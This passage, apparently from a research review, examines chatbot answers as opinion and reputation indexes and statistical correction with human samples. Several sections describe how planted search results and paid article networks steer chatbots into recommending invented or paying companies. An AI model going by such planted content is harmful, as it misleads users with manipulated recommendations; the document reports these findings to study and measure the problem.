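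*Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026), by the marketing agency Fractl, tested the effect under controlled conditions. Fractl gave nine models six search results about competing companies, five of them real and one either real or invented, and asked for recommendations. It ran the test 6,048 times, varying the order of the results, the tone of the page and the instructions. When the prompt invited the models to use the search results, six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56% to 65%, though Opus often added a warning. Claude Fable 5, the newest, did so in 31% and in the other runs explained why it had left the company out.

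When Fractl added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to recommend only companies they were confident existed, eight of the nine listed the fake company in at most 4% of runs. Some of the eight also left out little-known real companies, so an analyst who adds such a sentence to keep out fakes may lower the scores of little-known companies.

The results for real companies matter more for a reputation index. A real company appeared in 85% to 100% of answers when one of the six search results was about it. When none was, it appeared in at most 17 of 48 runs, and with some models it never appeared. A company's share of such answers therefore depends mainly on which pages the search returns. Fame helped mostly when the pages were equally bland, because the best-known brands then tended to rank highest.

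Adding many mentions of a company to the training text seems to be less effective. OLMo 2's developer publishes the model's training text, so Fractl could count how often 128 companies appeared in it. After allowing for how much a company's name reveals about its business, the number of mentions explained about 3.5% of the differences in what the model had learned about the companies. This part of the study used a very small version of OLMo 2, and larger models may learn more from each mention. Fractl also wrote the search results itself and did not test whether a real search engine would find a planted page. Fractl discloses that it sells tools based on this research.

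Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *GEOHunter* that planted pages reach real chatbot answers. They studied generative engine optimisation, the business of writing and placing web pages so that chatbots will use them. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor, then traced the accounts that published them and other accounts that promoted the same obscure clients at the same time. They found 1,985 accounts on three platforms and an estimated 466,357 paid articles. On one platform, Bilibili, the typical account had 9 followers, so the articles there can hardly have been meant for human readers.

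The researchers then asked nine chatbots and AI search products from China and the United States questions that the network's articles targeted. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, and the higher one includes any page that names the client, some of which may be genuine coverage. On eight of the products, the network's clients appeared in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the clients might have appeared without the articles. But when they asked Baidu's Wenxin to rank road bikes, two of its three answers repeated a slogan from one client's campaign that calls its brand king.

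Political indices are vulnerable to planted content too. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions point to user-generated content, which almost anyone can publish. Reading the cited pages may not reveal which articles were paid for, because each one looks ordinary. Tang and colleagues had to examine the accounts and check whether several promoted the same little-known client on the same day. An analyst without that information can still check how much the index changes after removing answers that cite only user-generated pages.

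### The developer's influence

Post-training counts as contamination in the strict sense only if the developer is trying to affect the measurement. Developers usually have other aims, such as avoiding harm or partisanship, but the effect on an index can be the same. When Powdthavee and Geiger extended their test to American climate policies, Llama's predictions were off by an average of 3.7 points, Claude's by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's by 17. Gemini gave no predictions, probably because of a safety filter. An index that averages all four models would therefore include only three on this subject, and its level could jump for that reason alone.

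Differences in political lean are harder to trace. Voting Monitor's *Michigan Senate Race 2026* compares chatbots' answers about the candidates with polls and betting markets. Just before the election, the chatbots together favoured Abdul El-Sayed over Mike Rogers by about 51% to 45%, but one Grok model favoured Rogers by 12.5 points. Post-training, the training text or the web pages the model found might explain the difference.

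With an open-weight model, researchers can compare versions before and after post-training, as Parikh did for brand preferences. With a closed model, they can ask the same question about two subjects, such as rival parties, and compare the answers, refusals and hedging. A consistent difference shows that the index treats the two subjects differently, but it doesn't prove that post-training is the cause.

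### Answers that change opinion

A chatbot can also change the survey answers it is supposed to match. For *Can a prompt undo years brand building?*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive interviewed 28 people who were choosing products and asked them, before and after they used AI, which brands they would consider. One session halved the number who would consider GE, while lesser-known brands such as Rheem gained. The sample is too small to show how large the effect is in general, but the direction is plausible, since people who ask for advice often take it.

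Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* cites a finding that about 1 in 7 American voters used AI to get election information in 2024. If chatbots shifted those voters' support for a candidate by an average of 7 points, overall support would move by 1 point. A shift of that size could decide a close race, but a single poll could not detect it.

As more people use chatbots, this effect could make an index look more valid than it is. If chatbots describe a company as unreliable and their users come to agree, survey results will move towards the index, even though it did not accurately measure what people thought before. Researchers can test for the effect by randomly assigning some people to ask a chatbot about a subject, then comparing their survey answers with those of people who did not. They can also check whether opinion is moving towards the index faster among chatbot users than among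 everyone else.

### When contamination is harmless

Some indexes need a model that has read earlier measurements. If the construct is published opinion, such as what newspapers wrote about a company last year, a model that had read none of it would be useless. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the no-leakage condition holds automatically when the researcher has the entire population of interest, because the researcher isn't generalising beyond it. The conclusions then apply only to that collection of texts. Giving the model the articles in the prompt is still better than relying on its memory, because the analyst then knows exactly what it has read. Paid articles remain a problem, because many articles from one vendor shouldn't be counted as separate opinions.

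Contamination by polls can also help forecasters. Election forecasts are expected to use polls, and Wheeler's ten chatbots did better with them than without. Wu's scores for federal agencies depended on the models having learned from what people wrote about the agencies before the layoffs, and only text from afterwards would have contaminated the scores. Remembering last year's V-Dem scores helps a model fill a gap in a table but not measure how a country has changed since.

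Contamination does damage when an analyst counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the polls put a candidate at 47% and a chatbot exposed to them also answers 47%. An analyst who reports that the two methods agree, or averages them and claims a smaller margin of error, is treating the same interviews as two independent sources. If the polls are 5 points off, as they were for the House in 2026, the chatbot will be too.

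## Can a sample of human answers correct the errors?

An analyst can interview a few hundred people, use their answers to measure how far off the model is, and subtract the error, a method called rectification. The analyst doesn't need to understand why the model is wrong, and in principle the method gives the precision of a larger survey for the price of a smaller one.

### Subtracting the error

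Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current form. The analyst needs a small sample of $n$ people who answered the question and a large file, such as a census extract, with background facts about $N$ people who didn't. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr),$$

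where $f$ is the model's prediction from a person's background facts (written $\tilde{X}_i$ for people in the file and $X_i$ for people in the sample) and $Y_i$ is a sampled person's real answer. The first term is the model's average over the large file. The second is the average gap between what the sampled people said and what the model predicted for them.

Suppose the model predicts that 55% of people in the large file disapprove of the president. It predicts 56% for the 500 people interviewed, but only 49% of them disapprove. The correction is −7 points, so the estimate is 48%. Starting from the 49% in the interviews gives the same result: one point is subtracted because, judging by the model's predictions, these 500 people are by chance slightly more hostile to the president than the population.

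The estimate stays unbiased no matter how poor the model is. On average, the model's predictions are the same in the sample as in the large file, so they cancel and leave the true average. If the model answered "approve" for everybody, the formula would return the result of the interviews alone.

The correction works under two conditions. The human sample and the file of chatbot answers must represent the same population, either because both are random draws from it or because the analyst has weighted them to match. The model also must not have learned from the human answers used for the correction. If it has, its errors on those people will look smaller than on everyone else, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

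Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator, with predictions from ordinary regressions.

### What 500 interviews gain

On a question that splits the public 50–50, 500 interviews have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.24 points. Suppose that the model's answers also split evenly, that they correlate at 0.4 with the answers of the individuals they predict, and that the supply of model answers is unlimited. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the gap between human and model answers, whose variance is

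$$0.25 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.30.$$

The standard error is now $\sqrt{0.30/500}$, or 2.45 points, which is larger than it would be using the human answers alone. The correction has removed the model's bias but added its noise. When the model's answers vary as much as people's do, the plain correction improves on the human sample alone only if the correlation between the two sets of answers is above 0.5.

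Some of the same researchers addressed this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the model a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{file}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human answer, and the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the model's average predictions for the file and the sample. A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With unlimited model answers, the best weight is the covariance between human and model answers divided by the variance of the model's answers, which is 0.4 in this example. The standard error falls to

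$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times (1 - 0.4^2)}{500}} \approx 2.05 \text{ points}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of ordinary interviews that would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{500}{0.84} \approx 595,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. An unlimited supply of model answers is therefore worth 95 interviews. The gain shrinks quickly as the correlation falls, because the formula squares it:

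| Correlation | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, best weight | 500 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1,389 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 781 |
| 0.4 | 2.45 | 2.05 | 595 |
| 0.2 | 2.83 | 2.19 | 521 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.22 | 505 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 500 |

When model and human answers correlate at 0.2, about the average for the digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, adding the model's answers to 500 interviews improves precision as much as 21 more interviews would. Generating more model answers barely helps after the first few thousand. At a correlation of 0.4, model answers for 10,000 people already make the 500 interviews as precise as 590.

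The analyst also has to estimate the best weight from the same few interviews, and the error in that estimate can outweigh the benefit of the correction. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed answers, the weighted correction improves on the interviews alone only if the correlation between chatbot and human answers is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of interviews. That threshold is 0.04 with 500 interviews, 0.10 with 100 and 0.24 with 20. The paper also finds that using the same interviews to set the weight and calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. Splitting the interviews in half and using each half to set the weight for the other avoids this, but raises the threshold for 100 interviews to 0.14.

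### A test with 100 interviews

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested correction on two American panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. In one, a government health survey, about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in a day, and the target was average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories. The other was Pew's panel, from which the researchers took a question on whether people live better than their parents did at the same age and one on how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions.

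Four small models simulated the respondents in up to four ways. The simplest was a prompt with demographic facts. Another added a character sketch that a second model had written from the person's earlier answers. In the other two, the researchers fine-tuned the model, either on earlier rounds of the same survey or on a large collection of other Pew questions. They then drew 100 people as the human sample and treated the rest as people whose answers were missing. Error in this table is the gap between the estimate and the true average, as a percentage of the true average, and is an average over the three questions:

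| Simulation method | Error, model alone | Error after weighted correction | 100 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | 103 to 106 |
| Character sketch | 51% | 5.4% | 101 to 114 |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 101 to 103 |
| Fine-tuned on other questions | 86% | 3.5% | 101 to 102 |

The abstract gives the error from simulation alone as 24% to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. The baseline used people's answers from the previous day for the diet question and random answers for the Pew questions, and its average error was lower than that of any of the four simulations.

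Error fell from 35% or more to about 5% or less, mostly because of the 100 interviews. The model improved their precision by at most 14%, and usually by much less (last column). Without any model, the same interviews would have had errors only a few per cent larger, perhaps 5.2% instead of 5.0%. The weights were also small, averaging 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The plain correction, with a weight of 1, reduced the value of 100 interviews to that of 57 to 68.

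The models could not distinguish between people with the same description. They received identical descriptions of white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kg and followed no special diet, but these women's daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. Even the best method's estimates of individual intake were off by an average of 815 kilocalories.

Krsteski and colleagues repeated the test on a question about how much money people would want to take part in a risky vaccine trial. With the model's answers added, 100 interviews were as informative as 102 at most. Using the same people's earlier answers instead gave a gain of 584%, because people mostly repeated themselves.

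### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the model before the correction, but they can't then use the same answers to measure the error. Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 1,000 answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest, at around 1%, when they used 20% of the answers for fine-tuning, and averaged 3% when they used 60% or more. The gain in effective sample size grew with the share used for fine-tuning, but only from about 0.3% to 1.2%. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

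For a single question, using even 20% of the answers for fine-tuning seems a poor choice. The gains must be relative to the answers kept for correction, since a corrected sample of 200 could hardly be more precise than 1,000 interviews. If 200 answers go to fine-tuning, the remaining 800 give about the precision of 803 interviews, fewer than the original 1,000. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a team that will reuse the model on many questions. Krsteski and colleagues suggest using all the answers for fine-tuning if the aim is a good model for follow-up questions, but that leaves none to correct its replies.

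### Larger surveys and other methods

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied correction to 83 questions from two large American surveys, 37 on opinions and 46 on health. Their large file was the American Community Survey, with more than 3 million people. The best language model results raised the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health. For the 3,544 people in the opinion survey, a 2.8% gain equals about 99 more interviews.

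Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health. A gain of 7.5% means that the background facts explained about 7% of the variation in people's answers. The models had learned from tens of thousands of real answers, so a chatbot, however capable, probably couldn't do much better unless it knew more about each person.

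Chatbots have an advantage on new questions, for which no earlier answers exist. GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's ratings of their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as those of a statistical model trained on data from 1,000 people. But self-rated health was one of the most predictable questions in the study, and most opinions were much harder to predict.

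Political scientists have a closely related method for coding texts, called design-based supervised learning. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) had people label a random subset of documents and used those labels to correct a model's labels for the whole collection. In 18 tasks, bias was low and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The researcher has to know each document's chance of being selected for human labelling, but the chances needn't be equal. When they are equal and the target is a simple average, the method is the same as the plain correction.

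*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) shows why even accurate labels need correction. It describes a simulation in which the model's labels were right 90% of the time, but when researchers used them directly in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The model's errors were related to the variable under study, so they didn't cancel out.

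Researchers planning a mixed-subjects design use the weighted correction to calculate which combination of paid participants and cheap model answers gives the required precision for a given budget. In their main demonstration, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between model and human answers. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure the model's bias would be just as happy using that data alone. Many probably would be if the model answers increased the effective sample size by only 13% or less.

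### Putting interviews where the model is weakest

A survey with many questions can gain more by giving some questions more interviews than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, define a question's rectification difficulty as the variance that remains after the best use of the model's answers. If every interview costs the same and every question matters equally, the best number of interviews for a question is proportional to the square root of its difficulty. A question with four times the remaining variance should therefore get twice as many interviews.

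They tested this on 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, the digital twin collection, and 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The model's answers did not help on 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, where the best weight was zero. With the same number of interviews for every question, the weighted correction cut the average squared error by only 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second. Reallocating the interviews among questions increased the reduction to 11.4% and 10.5%.

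Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimated the difficulty of new questions without a pilot survey, by training a program on past questions to predict difficulty from wording. The program's ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.73 in one survey and 0.48 in the other. If its predictions are wrong, the survey becomes less efficient but the estimates stay valid. Some of the benefit may not depend on the chatbot, though. When the best weight for the chatbot's answers is zero, a question's difficulty is how much people's answers vary, and statisticians have recommended more interviews for more variable answers since the 1930s.

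### How many people is a model worth?

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimates how many people a model can stand in for on a question that has no human answers. It uses old questions with known human results and builds a confidence interval for each from a growing number of simulated answers. The interval narrows as answers are added, and eventually it shrinks around the model's wrong value and misses the human one. The number of answers at which this starts to happen too often, after an adjustment, is the number of people the model is worth.

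GPT-4o's answers to Pew opinion questions were about as informative as a sample of 58 people, the highest figure among eight models. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, no model matched a sample of more than about 20 people. A sample of 58 people has a standard error of 6.6 points on a 50–50 question, which gives a rough idea of how far off GPT-4o tends to be.

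A model used on its own is worth a fixed number of people, 58 in the worked example. In a weighted correction, its contribution grows with the human sample. At a correlation of 0.4, it adds the equivalent of 95 interviews to a sample of 500 and 952 to a sample of 5,000.

### Where correction fails

Correction works best for the overall result, but analysts often want results for small groups. A sample of 500 might include 20 people from a group that makes up 4% of the population. On a question that splits 50–50, an estimate from those 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The chatbot's answers reduce that error only if their correlation with the human answers within the group is above about 0.24.

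Applying the overall correction to each group is also risky, because the model's errors differ between groups. When Krsteski and colleagues tried this on the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined, including from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

Correction also can't repair a human sample that misses certain kinds of people. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't by itself fix bias from people who refuse to take part. Suppose people who distrust institutions hang up on pollsters, and their background facts don't distinguish them from people who answer. The model's errors then differ between the two groups, but the analyst can measure them only for the people who answer. Pollsters' ordinary weighting also uses much of the information that a model gets from a demographic description, so the method may improve a well-weighted poll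 less than it improves a simple average.

Researchers can't measure a model's error on a question that people haven't answered. Using a correction from another question is unsafe, because a model's error can be several times larger on one question than on another, as it was in Morris's 2025 test. Huang and colleagues' intervals can cover a new question, but only if we assume that it resembles the old ones.

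Success on past studies isn't a reliable guide either. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

The method assumes that the survey respondents are human. Wei and Zhu cite warnings that AI-written responses threaten the integrity of surveys. Suppose that 47% of the public disapproves of the president, the model's figure is 55%, and 10% of the 500 respondents are bots that answer exactly as the model does. The corrected estimate will average 47.8%, a small error. But the bots also raise the apparent correlation between human and model answers from 0.40 to about 0.46, so the analyst would report an effective sample size of about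 634 instead of 595, although only 450 people took part.

Finally, some constructs have no agreed human standard. An analyst could raise GPT-4o's democracy scores so that their average matches that of V-Dem's experts, but the corrected scores would then include any bias in the experts' ratings. To correct an index of corporate reputation, an analyst would first have to choose whether to survey customers, investors or the general public, and each group could give a different result.
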